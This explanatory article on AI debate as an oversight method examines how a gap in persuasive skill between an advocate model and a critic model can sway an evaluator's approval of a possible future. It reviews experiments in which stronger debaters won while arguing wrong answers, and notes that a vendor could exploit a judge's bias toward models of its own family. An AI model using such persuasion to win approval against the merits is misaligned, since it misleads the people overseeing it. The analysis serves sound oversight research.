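# Unequal skill between the AI model arguing for a future and the model arguing against it

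## Two models describing one future to an evaluator

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. Researchers mostly test the method on questions with a known answer, but it could also be used to judge a possible future. One model would describe the future favourably, the other would describe it damningly, and a person or a third model would approve or reject it. If one model is more persuasive, the verdict may depend on that difference in skill rather than on the merits of the future. Experimenters can try to remove the difference by running the same model on both sides, pairing models with equal ratings, or swapping the models' roles.

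The evaluator is whoever gives the verdict (the debate experiments use the word "judge"). The advocate is the model that argues for the future, and the critic is the model that argues against it.

An evaluator has to judge a future from a description, because the future has not happened and even a complete simulation would hold far more than anyone could read. Somebody has to choose what goes into that description. For example, a city of a million people might hand its transport and policing to automated systems. The advocate might write that road deaths have fallen almost to nothing, that a car arrives within three minutes at any hour, and that no police officer has shot anyone in six years. The critic might write that the system logs every journey and refuses rides to four thousand residents it rates as risky, and that nobody at city hall can explain why a given resident is on the list.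 All of this can be true of the same city, so either model can move the verdict a long way without lying, just by choosing which features to describe.

The evaluator gets two descriptions because an advocate working alone would leave out the list of refused residents, and a critic has a strong incentive to find it. This only partly solves the problem, because the evaluator still will not learn about a feature that neither model mentions, such as what happens to the neighbouring towns.

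### Reading the descriptions alone or together

The evaluator can read each description on its own. Approval is the probability that the evaluator accepts the future after reading. Suppose approval of the city is 80% after the favourable text alone and 30% after the damning text alone. The approval bracket is then the range from 30% to 80%. If the evaluator is a model, one starts it afresh for each text. Human evaluators would remember the first text, so one needs a separate group for each. The wider the bracket, the more influence whoever picks the description has over the verdict.

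The evaluator can also read both texts together, as in a debate, and give one verdict. Approval may then fall anywhere in the bracket, or even outside it if a clumsy attack makes the city look better than praise did. One text also has to come first, and the order can affect the verdict. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) covers subjective questions, where neither the judge nor the debaters have a correct answer to consult, and reports a significant bias towards the second speaker when debaters take turns.

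A pair of descriptions lacks the rounds of rebuttal in a full debate, but the loss may be small. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticised it, much like an advocate and a critic. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge's performance, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. However, a program could verify the answers to those problems, and they give a judge more to check than a dispute over a city's future does.

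The evaluator also has a different task in each format. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) compared the two on fifteen appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had split in every case, so there was no agreed answer. Language models wrote the arguments for each party, and twenty model set-ups acted as judge. In the paper's "trilateral" setting, the judge read one argument for each side. In the "bilateral" setting, it first decided the case on the facts alone and then read an argument for the opposite result.

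The small model GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, looked the steadiest in the trilateral setting because the identity of the advocates affected its decisions least. Yet when given only the opposing argument, it abandoned its original decision in 82% of trials. Suttle and Lillis suggest that a judge that can't tell which of two arguments is better can't follow the better one, and decides more or less at random. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed this model's verdict in 58% of trials, which fits their explanation. An evaluator of the city could likewise have a very wide bracket and still give joint verdicts that barely respond to the quality of the writing, so that steadiness would not be evidence of good judgment.

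### Debate as first proposed

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

Their example is choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which puts her ahead until Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent resigns because it expects that no further statement would change the judge's mind. The judge never reads a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments and replies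 as a large tree and the debate as one path through it. If both agents always choose their best move, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

In theory, a judge who can only check a single answer can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. If the same judge watches a debate, it can settle problems in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which contains every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This result assumes that both debaters play optimally, so it gives no guarantee about a debate between a good player and a poor one.

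The holiday example shows how much debate depends on the players being equally skilled. If Bali is the better trip but Bob has never heard of expedited passports, the debate ends without his rebuttal and the traveller goes to Alaska. Irving and colleagues based the whole method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which helps only if the opponent is able to refute the lie. They acknowledged that debate relies on agents "approximately matched in strength", because an Alice who is too strong may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot refute. They thought an even match would be easy to arrange, since a single model can play both sides. They gave more space to the advantage of speaking first or second, and suggested offsetting it with simultaneous statements or with bonus points like those the second player receives in the board game Go.

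Later researchers kept the assumption. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, describe debate as a contest between "equally-capable" experts, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use nearly the same words. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe the point of debate as using a second superhuman system to find the flaws in the first one's output.

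The only experiment in the 2018 paper concerns the selection of features. An image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Irving and colleagues then had two players take turns revealing three pixels each. One player claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and neither could fake a pixel. The true digit won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed. So a judge can do much better when two opponents choose the evidence than when it is chosen at random. But the same search procedure played both sides, and the images had a right answer.

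Judging the city differs from the proposal in three ways. First, debaters in the 2018 game may choose what to argue, and both may argue for the same thing, whereas the advocate and the critic are assigned sides, as the players in the digit experiment were. Second, the holiday argument works only if the judge can rank any two destinations. A traveller who would be happy in either place can end up in whichever is pitched better, and many residents could be talked into or out of the automated city in the same way. Third, nothing ensures that the two models are equally skilled. The firm selling the systems might supply the newest model available as advocate, while the council runs an older and cheaper one as critic.

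### Measuring judges and debaters

To test whether the second debater helps, experimenters need a comparison without one, so Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy. A single model or person argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. The researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, in which a person rates one system's output and, if unable to tell true from false, rewards whatever sounds true.

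Their questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. They measured judge accuracy, the share of sessions in which the judge picked the correct answer. When the debaters were people, many of them from a university debating team, accuracy was 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, they found no difference between the two. In a more recent experiment, Carro and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read the arguments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same.

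An evaluator who reads only one description of the city is in a single-turn consultancy, and the approval bracket is a pair of these, one for each side. When experimenters know the right answer, they average the evaluator's accuracy across the pair. The invented evaluator above approves the city 80% of the time after reading the advocate's text and 30% of the time after reading the critic's. The evaluator's average accuracy would be 55% if approving were correct and 45% if rejecting were correct. Nobody knows which answer is correct for a real future, so the two approval rates have to stay separate.

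Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used the same kind of story questions. It distinguishes self-play, in which copies of one model argue against each other, from cross-play, in which different debaters meet. Khan and colleagues define judge accuracy in debate by self-play, and Carro and colleagues also used one model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both sides. The accuracy figures in both papers therefore describe debates in which neither side had the better model, and they cannot show how a council will fare when the vendor's model is stronger.

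Studying unequal skill requires cross-play, in which debaters of different skill levels argue against each other. Khan and colleagues varied the debaters' skill partly through best-of-N sampling. The debater writes N versions of an argument, and a second model, the preference model, selects the one it rates most persuasive. This requires no training, only more computing time, and they used N up to 16. An advocate for the city could do the same by drafting sixteen descriptions and submitting the one most likely to please the evaluator. Using this and a technique in which the debater revises its argument after criticism, they created twenty debaters from four language models and ran a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

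A tournament yields win rates, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. To turn these into a scale of skill, Khan and colleagues fitted Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. If the two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, then

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400)).

If one debater is rated 100 and the other 0, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, the first debater should win 1/1.56 of the debates, or 64%. Equal ratings give 50%. Only the difference between the ratings affects the expected win rate, so adding 1,000 to both doesn't change it. The ratings also depend on the judge who produced the win rates, since another judge may find other debaters convincing.

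Some answers are easier to defend than others, so a debater might win only because it was assigned the easier one. Khan and colleagues therefore had each pair of debaters swap answers and averaged the two win rates, so that the rating would reflect skill and not the assigned answer. An evaluator judging the city instead needs to know how defensible it is, regardless of the two writers' skill. A single verdict on a fixed advocate and a fixed critic depends on both skill and defensibility. Suppose the evaluator reads both descriptions and approves the city with probability 64%. That could happen if the writers were equally good and the city was moderately attractive. It could also happen if the cases for approving and rejecting the city were equally strong, but the advocate was rated 100 points above the critic. The second explanation is plausible because stronger debaters do tend to win.

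## Experiments on whether the stronger debater wins

Cross-play shows which debater wins, and self-play shows how accurate the judge is when the debaters are equally skilled. Neither measures how often a strong advocate would win a council's approval for a city that deserved rejection. Measuring that requires looking at debates in which the stronger model argued for the wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues measured both wins and accuracy, and published enough detail about individual matches to put limits on how often a strong debater won while arguing for the wrong answer. They ran the debates in December 2023, with models several generations older than today's.

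### A tournament of twenty debaters

Of the twenty debaters, seven used GPT-4-Turbo, seven used Claude 2.1, five used GPT-3.5-Turbo and one used Claude 1.3. Debaters with the same model differed in how many drafts they chose from and in whether they revised a draft after criticism. One GPT-4-Turbo debater chose from 32 drafts, and the others chose from at most 16.

Each question came with two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that human readers had rated most tempting. Only the debaters could read the story. They wrote at the same time over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and software marked every quotation that matched the story's text. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, read each debate twice, with the debaters in reverse order the second time, because the order could affect its verdict.

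Playing all 190 possible pairings would have cost too much, so Khan and colleagues used the Swiss system from chess. They began with a provisional ranking, paired each debater with the closest-ranked opponent it had not yet met, and re-ranked the debaters by wins after each round. Four rounds gave 40 matches. Each match covered 291 questions. The debaters argued each question twice, swapping answers the second time, so a match consisted of 582 debates.

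Most matches were close. The winner took a median of 57% of the debates, and less than two thirds in 35 of the 40 matches. This is partly because the Swiss system pairs debaters who are close in the ranking. In the five lopsided matches, the loser always used GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest of the four models.

Khan and colleagues computed each debater's strength from its wins, so asking whether the stronger debater won is somewhat circular. The ranking is informative mainly because other judges produced a similar one. Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both of them, like the original judge, put the versions of GPT-4-Turbo that chose from 8, 16 or 32 drafts in the top three places, and put the same four versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo at the bottom, in the same order. The judges agreed less about the middle of the ranking. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, six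 of the 40 matches had a different winner, although the original judge had scored each of those six closer than 60 to 40.

A better underlying model helped a debater most, but extra drafting and revision could make up for a worse one. A Claude 2.1 debater that combined drafting and revision beat the plain version of GPT-4-Turbo in 55% of their debates. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts beat its own single-draft version in 77% of debates. However, GPT-4-Turbo did no better with 32 drafts than with 16. A council with an older model as its critic could therefore offset some of its disadvantage by having the critic write more drafts. The vendor could do the same with its advocate, unless more drafts had already stopped helping that model.

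### The advantage of having the correct answer

A debater's overall rating conceals how much its success depends on which answer it argues for. Khan and colleagues therefore also treated each debater as two players, one that always has the correct answer and one that always has the wrong one, and fitted a rating to each. When debater 1 has the correct answer, its chance of beating debater 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((I2 − C1)/400)),

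where C1 is debater 1's rating with the correct answer and I2 is debater 2's rating with the wrong one.

Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer than when they argued for the wrong one, and the difference was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with the other two judges. If this held everywhere, persuasive skill would be less dangerous than it looks, because greater skill would help debaters defend true answers more than false ones.

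Some of this advantage probably comes from the set-up, because a debater with the correct answer can usually find real quotations from the story to support it. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, the judge became less accurate.

The models also tended to concede when they were arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues attribute this to training that promotes honesty, and they repeatedly rewrote their prompts to reduce it. They point out that if a model conceded every time it argued for the wrong answer, the judge would be perfectly accurate but the method would be useless. A debater without this tendency might argue for wrong answers better than these models did, which would make arguing for the right answer less of an advantage.

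Quotations would help less in the dispute about the automated city, because no text settles whether the city deserves approval and both sides can quote accurate facts.

### Accuracy when one model argues both sides

To test how skill affects accuracy, Khan and colleagues had each of the twenty debaters argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debater had a higher overall rating. When GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides, choosing each argument from 16 drafts, the judge picked the correct answer about 76% of the time. The judge scored 48% with no help, which is no better than guessing, and 92.5% when it could read the story.

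In self-play, the judge is right whenever the copy arguing for the correct answer beats the copy arguing for the wrong one. Both copies have the same overall skill, so accuracy depends only on the difference between the debater's two ratings. If the formula above also holds for copies, an accuracy of 76% corresponds to a difference of about 200 points. Accuracy rose with skill because more skilled debaters had a larger difference between their two ratings.

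The result therefore applies when both sides become more persuasive together. If only the vendor upgrades its model, the advocate argues better whether or not the city deserves approval, and the critic does not improve to match.

Even in self-play, the benefit depended on how the debaters became more persuasive. In the main experiment, the same model picked the best drafts and judged the debates. When Khan and colleagues used a different model, GPT-4-Base, to pick the drafts, accuracy fell and was less strongly linked to skill. The two models rated arguments differently, so the drafts GPT-4-Base picked were not always the best ones for persuading the judge.

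The contrast that Michael and colleagues found between human debaters and GPT-4 may also mean that debate works only when the debaters are reasonably good. But people debated people and GPT-4 debated GPT-4, so the experiment cannot show how people would do against GPT-4. People also differ from GPT-4 in ways other than debating skill.

Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic described a related experiment in a 2023 progress update. It used the same kind of story questions, but with only one turn of debate and with debaters trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call these results promising and cite them, along with those of Khan and colleagues, as evidence of a stronger link between skill and accuracy than they found in their own work.

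### When the stronger debater has the wrong answer

Khan and colleagues list one win rate for each of the 40 matches. Each rate appears to be an average over both ways of assigning the answers, since evenly matched debaters score about 50% even though arguing for the correct answer is an advantage. Readers can use this average to calculate the lowest possible win rate for the stronger debater when it argued for the wrong answer, but not the actual rate.

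In the most one-sided match, a Claude 2.1 debater that revised its arguments won 86.5% of 582 debates against a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater that wrote a single draft. The Claude debater had the wrong answer in half of the debates, or 291. Even if all of its roughly 79 losses were among those, it still won about 212 of them, or 73%. A debater that has the wrong answer in half its debates and wins a share m of all of them must win at least a share 2m − 1 of those in which it has the wrong answer.

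The table applies this arithmetic to the five matches in which one debater won more than two thirds of the debates. The last column gives that debater's share of wins when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts.

| Winner | Loser | Winner's share of all debates | Lowest possible share with the wrong answer | Winner's share with GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, with revision | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 draft | 86.5% | 73% | 70.5% |
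| GPT-4-Turbo, 4 drafts and revision | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2 drafts | 82.9% | 66% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 drafts | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 8 drafts | 81.9% | 64% | 69.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 drafts | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 draft | 77.4% | 55% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1, 4 drafts and revision | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 drafts | 72.5% | 45% | 59.7% |

In the first four matches, the stronger debater won most of the debates in which it had the wrong answer, even though its opponent had the correct answer, the full story and a tool that confirmed its quotations. In one of those matches, both debaters used the same model, and the stronger debater's only advantage was having more drafts to choose from.

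The arithmetic is much less useful for close matches. A debater that won 57% of all its debates, the median for winners, must have won at least 14% of those in which it had the wrong answer. It probably won less than 57% of them, since having the correct answer helps.

The ratings suggest roughly how large a skill gap lets a debater win with the wrong answer. If GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts loses about 200 rating points when it has the wrong answer, it would win about half of those debates against an opponent rated about 200 points below it at arguing for correct answers. It would usually beat weaker opponents. Gaps that large existed in the tournament. Averaged over the three judges, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts had an overall rating of 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts had −60. The gap between them at arguing for correct answers was probably larger, since the better debater gains more from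 having the correct answer.

A weaker debater can lose a winnable case by missing the evidence for it. When people judged debates about a story between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, the most common cause of a wrong verdict was that the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotations. The story often contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the debater did not use it. A weaker model arguing against the city could likewise overlook the list of refused residents.

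The winners' margins also depended on the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the less accurate judge, gave them smaller margins on the same transcripts, and none of its win rates is high enough to prove that a debater won most of the debates in which it argued for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that stronger judges spread the debaters over a wider range of ratings, because they can tell good arguments from bad ones more easily. So a council that switched to a more capable evaluator might get one that judges the evidence better but also responds more to a gap in skill. The steady but apparently random judge in the appeal cases of Suttle and Lillis fits this pattern.

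### A weaker pattern on other kinds of question

Khan and colleagues had reason to doubt that debate would help as much without a story hidden from the judge. In earlier tests, they had GPT-4 both debate and judge questions from ten standard benchmarks, where the judge knew as much as the debaters. On nine of the ten benchmarks, debate made the judge less accurate than it was when answering alone. Using a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 as the debaters brought no improvement either.

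Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied this problem using nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Five sets had no hidden text and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, including common misconceptions. The ninth combined text with images.

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides before four judges, three of them weaker than itself. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. On questions with no text hidden from the judges, debate helped the two middling judges little or not at all compared with answering alone, and it made the strongest and weakest judges less accurate.

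The cross-play experiment used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that chose from four drafts. The debaters wrote opening arguments but no rebuttals, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged a sample of 512 debates. The ratings are rough because each of the ten pairs had only about fifty debates on average, compared with 582 per match in the earlier tournament.

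More capable models tended to have higher ratings here too, except GPT-3.5, which was rated lower than its general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge favored arguments written by models from its own family. If they are right, some of the apparent skill gap between debaters comes from the judge's bias, and a vendor could gain an advantage by choosing an advocate from the judge's model family.

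All five debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, particularly on questions without a hidden article. Unlike in the tournament, this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. It may have grown slightly on questions with a hidden article, but there was no clear trend on the others. The link between debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy was also weaker than in the tournament. Better debaters made the judge more accurate on questions with a hidden article, but on the others neither the ratings nor the accuracy varied much. Choosing from four drafts raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without making the judge significantly more accurate.

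An advantage from being right that grows as models get stronger would partly offset a growing gap in skill between the debaters. If a stronger model gains no more from being right than a weaker one does, nothing limits how much its skill can help a wrong answer win. The evidence for such a limit comes mostly from one kind of question, and Kenton and colleagues say the earlier finding may not generalise robustly to other kinds.

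One reason for the difference may be that a more persuasive debater is of limited help to a judge that fails to follow a correct objection. The researchers read twelve debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In eleven, the judge had made a logical mistake of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

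The city council, like the evaluator in the article experiments, depends on the two writers for nearly everything it knows. Debaters in those experiments had a lot of influence over the verdict. A tool checked their quotations against the article, but the council has no article to check the writers' claims against.

### Judges who hear only one side

When one debater is too weak to answer the other, the judge hears only one competent speaker, almost as in consultancy. Consultancy is therefore a useful approximation of a very large skill gap. Khan and colleagues found that skill had the opposite effect in consultancy. As consultants chose from more drafts, they became more persuasive and the judge became less accurate, because the extra drafts helped most when the consultant had the wrong answer. With GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts, the judge's accuracy was 54%, compared with 76% when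 a copy of the model argued against it.

Greater skill improved the judge's accuracy when the opponent was equally skilled and reduced it when there was no opponent. The effect must reverse at some skill gap between these extremes, but Khan and colleagues do not give the judge's accuracy for each unequal pair, so their results don't show how large that gap is.

Kenton and colleagues compared the same two extremes when the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could choose its own answer. When it chose wrongly, judges noticed the mistake much more often if a copy of the model argued against it than if it argued alone. Judges were somewhat less accurate with the copy when the model had chosen correctly, because the copy then argued for the wrong answer.

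Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 Americans to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants already held mainstream views about the disease, and half held sceptical ones. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Participants gave a verdict, discussed the claim with one or two AI advisers over three rounds, and then gave a second verdict. GPT-4o played every adviser, so the debates were self-play.

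Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). In 140 of the consultancy sessions, a participant started with the right answer and the unopposed consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of those participants still had the right answer at the end. In another 83 sessions, the participant started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, and 74.7% changed their minds. GPT-4o was therefore more persuasive when it argued for the right answer.

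An equally skilled opponent limited this damage, at least for participants with mainstream views. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates. Sceptical participants showed no significant difference between the two formats. The comparison is somewhat biased towards debate, because Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first and then invited 51 participants back for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

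In another experiment, copies of GPT-4o that imitated people of various backgrounds and beliefs replaced the human judges. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when both debaters knew the judge's profile and could tailor their arguments to it, and 77.3% of the time when neither knew it. Tailoring therefore made little difference to accuracy when both sides could do it. The experiment did not include debates in which only one side had the profile, which is the situation a council would face if the vendor had studied its members and the critic had not.

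## How a difference in skill changes approval

The tournament shows that a large skill gap can make the wrong answer win, but not how much a gap of a given size would change a council's approval of the automated city. Adding a term for the city's quality to the Elo formula gives a rough estimate. This estimate comes from a simplified mathematical model rather than an experiment, and several of the model's assumptions are doubtful.

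### Adding merit and skill

Elo points measure odds on a logarithmic scale. If approval is p, the odds of approval are p/(1 − p), and approval in Elo points is 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)). An approval of 50% is therefore 0 points, 64% is 100 points and 36% is −100 points. For an evaluator who reads both descriptions together, the model is

approval in Elo points = merit + advocate's skill at praising − critic's skill at criticising.

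A future's merit is the approval it would get if the advocate and the critic were equally good at their roles. If the advocate is d points better than the critic, the odds of approval are 10^(d/400) times what they would be if the two were equally good. If the critic is d points better, the odds are divided by the same factor.

Sports statisticians use formulas of this kind. Elo is one form of the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts the result of each contest from the difference between two strengths. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) describes an extension that adds a constant for the home team, because teams win more often at home. A city's merit has a similar effect here, since a good city helps whichever model argues for it. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* covers a version with two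 strengths per team, one for home games and one for away games. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) similarly gives each AI model one rating for overseeing another model and a second for evading oversight.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), like Khan and colleagues, averages win rates over swapped sides to remove the effect of each side's merit. But the council wants to know which side has more merit.

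### The effect of a given gap

The table shows the approval that the formula predicts for two futures. If the describers were equally skilled, one future would get 50% approval because its merit is neutral, and the other would get 60%.

| Skill gap in points | Factor applied to the odds | Neutral future, advocate better | 60% future, advocate better | 60% future, critic better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
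| 50 | 1.33 | 57% | 67% | 53% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 64% | 73% | 46% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 76% | 83% | 32% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% | 94% | 13% |

A future that gets 60% approval when the two models are equally skilled gets 83% if the model praising it is 200 points better and 32% if the model attacking it is 200 points better. Gaps of about 200 points occurred in the tournament, but a much smaller gap can reverse the verdict. Because 60% approval is only 70 points above neutral, any critic with a lead of more than 70 points brings the future below 50%.

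The same gap in skill lowers approval less when a future is clearly good. If a future would get 95% approval with equally skilled describers, a critic with a 200-point lead reduces that only to 86%. Skill therefore matters most for contested futures, which are presumably the ones for which a council would commission two descriptions.

Lawsuits offer some evidence about how much advocates' skill matters. *Data-driven law firm rankings to reduce information asymmetry in legal disputes* (Mojon, Mahari and Lera, 2025) treats 60,540 American civil lawsuits as games between the plaintiff's firm and the defendant's firm, and ranks the firms with a version of the Bradley-Terry model. According to Stanford Law School's *When Reputation Isn't Enough* (2025), this method picks the winning side about 60% of the time, whereas the usual rankings by prestige, size and revenue have almost no correlation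 with success in court. A side with a 70-point lead would win 60% of the time, so the typical advantage the rankings detect is modest.

Even that advantage may not be all skill, since firms that win often may also choose stronger cases. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) forecast outcomes from the case record. The best predictor was the outcome of comparable earlier cases, followed by the area of law and the types of parties. Information about the law firms and judges added little. This doesn't show that merit matters more than skill because, as the paper points out, a good firm's influence may already be present in the pleadings. The council has the same difficulty separating its two writers' skill from the strength of their cases.

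### When the evaluator reads each description alone

The formula for joint reading uses only the difference between the two skills. When the evaluator reads one description at a time, there is no opponent's skill to subtract, so skill must be measured from a fixed zero point, which Elo does not provide. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) gives perfect play a rating of zero, which is possible because a program plays perfectly on small boards. The same method would not work for descriptions of a city, because nobody has written a perfect one.

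The experimenter can instead use approval with no description as the zero point. The experimenter asks whether the evaluator would approve of a city that hands its transport and policing to automated systems, and gives no further details. The advocate's skill is then how many points its text raises approval from that level, and the critic's skill is how many points its text lowers it.

Suppose the future's merit is neutral, the advocate's text adds 200 Elo points, and the critic's text subtracts 100. Approval is 76% after the advocate's text alone and 36% after the critic's alone, and these are the two ends of the bracket. The midpoint in Elo points is +50, or 57% approval. If the evaluator reads both texts together, the effects add up to +100, or 64%. Using the midpoint therefore halves the distortion from the skill gap compared with the joint verdict.

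The next table starts from this example and changes one thing at a time by 100 points.

| Change | Lower end | Upper end | Midpoint | Read together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 76% | 57% | 64% |
| Better advocate | 36% | 85% | 64% | 76% |
| Better critic | 24% | 76% | 50% | 50% |
| Both better | 24% | 85% | 57% | 64% |
| Better future | 50% | 85% | 70% | 76% |

A better advocate moves only the upper end of the bracket, and a better critic moves only the lower end. A better future raises both ends. The bracket is therefore more informative than a joint verdict. In the table, joint approval rises to 76% whether the advocate or the city improves, but the lower end of the bracket rises only if the city improves.

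The same bracket can indicate a better advocate or a better critic, depending on the starting level, which is how often the evaluator would approve the future with no description. The evaluator in the earlier example approved the city 80% of the time after the favourable text (+241 points) and 30% after the damning one (−147 points). If its starting level was 50%, the advocate moved it 94 points further than the critic did. If its starting level was 60%, the critic moved it 47 points further than the advocate did.

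More seriously, this method equates a future's merit with the opinion the evaluator held before reading anything, although the descriptions are meant to tell the evaluator things it does not know. If the city has almost eliminated road deaths, even a mediocre advocate can write a persuasive text. The 200 points in the example would then include some of the city's merit as well as the advocate's skill. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to give the same writers many futures and see which writer moved the evaluator further on average.

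The formula is easy to test when the evaluator is an AI model, because it predicts joint approval from three other measurements. In Elo points, joint approval should equal the upper end plus the lower end minus the starting level. For the city, which starts at 50%, that gives 63%. If the evaluator instead approved 45% of the time after reading both texts, the effects would not be additive for that evaluator. For example, the evaluator might give bad news more weight when it has something to compare the news with.

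### How large a handicap the correct side can bear

On questions with a known answer, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer takes the place of merit. Khan and colleagues fitted separate ratings for each debater when it argues for the correct answer (C) and when it argues for a wrong one (I). Under these ratings, debater 1 wins more than half of the debates in which it has the correct answer whenever C1 is greater than I2, even if debater 2 is the better debater overall.

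Suppose the opponent loses t points when it has to argue for a wrong answer, so that I2 = C2 − t. The condition C1 > I2 then becomes

C2 − C1 < t.

The correct side is still more likely to win if its opponent's lead in skill at arguing for correct answers is smaller than t. If the judge's accuracy in self-play is a, we can estimate t as 400 × log10(a/(1 − a)). An accuracy of 60% gives 70 points, and 70% gives 147.

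The tolerable handicap depends on the judge. The earlier figure of about 200 points for GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts used a GPT-4-Turbo judge. Khan and colleagues found that human judges reached 88% accuracy with the same kind of debater, which gives a tolerable handicap of about 346 points. This figure is less certain because the human judges saw fewer questions.

Winning more often than not is also a low standard. With t at 200 and a handicap of 150, the correct side wins only 57% of the time. These figures are averages, so the correct side could lose with a handicap well below 200 points on a question where the truth is unusually hard to defend.

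The formula treats a future the same way. If its merit is 70 points above neutral, it keeps majority approval until the critic leads by 70 points in skill. But nobody can use the self-play calculation to find out how large a lead is safe, because there is no set of futures with known answers to run it on.

### Whether the effects add up

Elo ratings assume that gaps add, so if A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 60, A should lead C by 110. In the match results that Khan and colleagues published, GPT-3.5-Turbo with 8 drafts beat its 4-draft version in 55.6% of debates, and the 4-draft version beat the 2-draft version in 57.9%. Adding the rating gaps implied by these win rates predicts that the 8-draft version would beat the 2-draft version in 63.3% of debates. The measured figure was 61.7%.

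The tournament contains nine groups of three debaters that all debated one another. In every group, the prediction is within about four percentage points of the result, a difference that chance could explain. Adding the gaps along a longer chain of four other matches predicts that Claude 2.1 with revision would beat single-draft GPT-3.5-Turbo 84% of the time, and it won 86.5%.

Additivity can fail badly in other contests. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, describe three players with a clear order of strength whom Elo ranks wrongly. If player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time, player 2 has the highest average win rate. Elo therefore gives player 2 the highest rating and predicts that player 1 will beat player 2 only about 39% of the time, when the true figure is 55%. A critic that nearly always beats careless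 advocates but is unremarkable against careful ones could be overrated in the same way.

Human debating also produces results that don't fit a single ranking. Henson and Dorasil (2014), in *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate*, studied rounds at the Tournament of Champions from 2004 to 2009 and found many cases in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. They also found that judges favoured one side of the motion and certain regions, and suggest this bias may explain the cycles. Some apparent failures of additivity may therefore come from biased judging.

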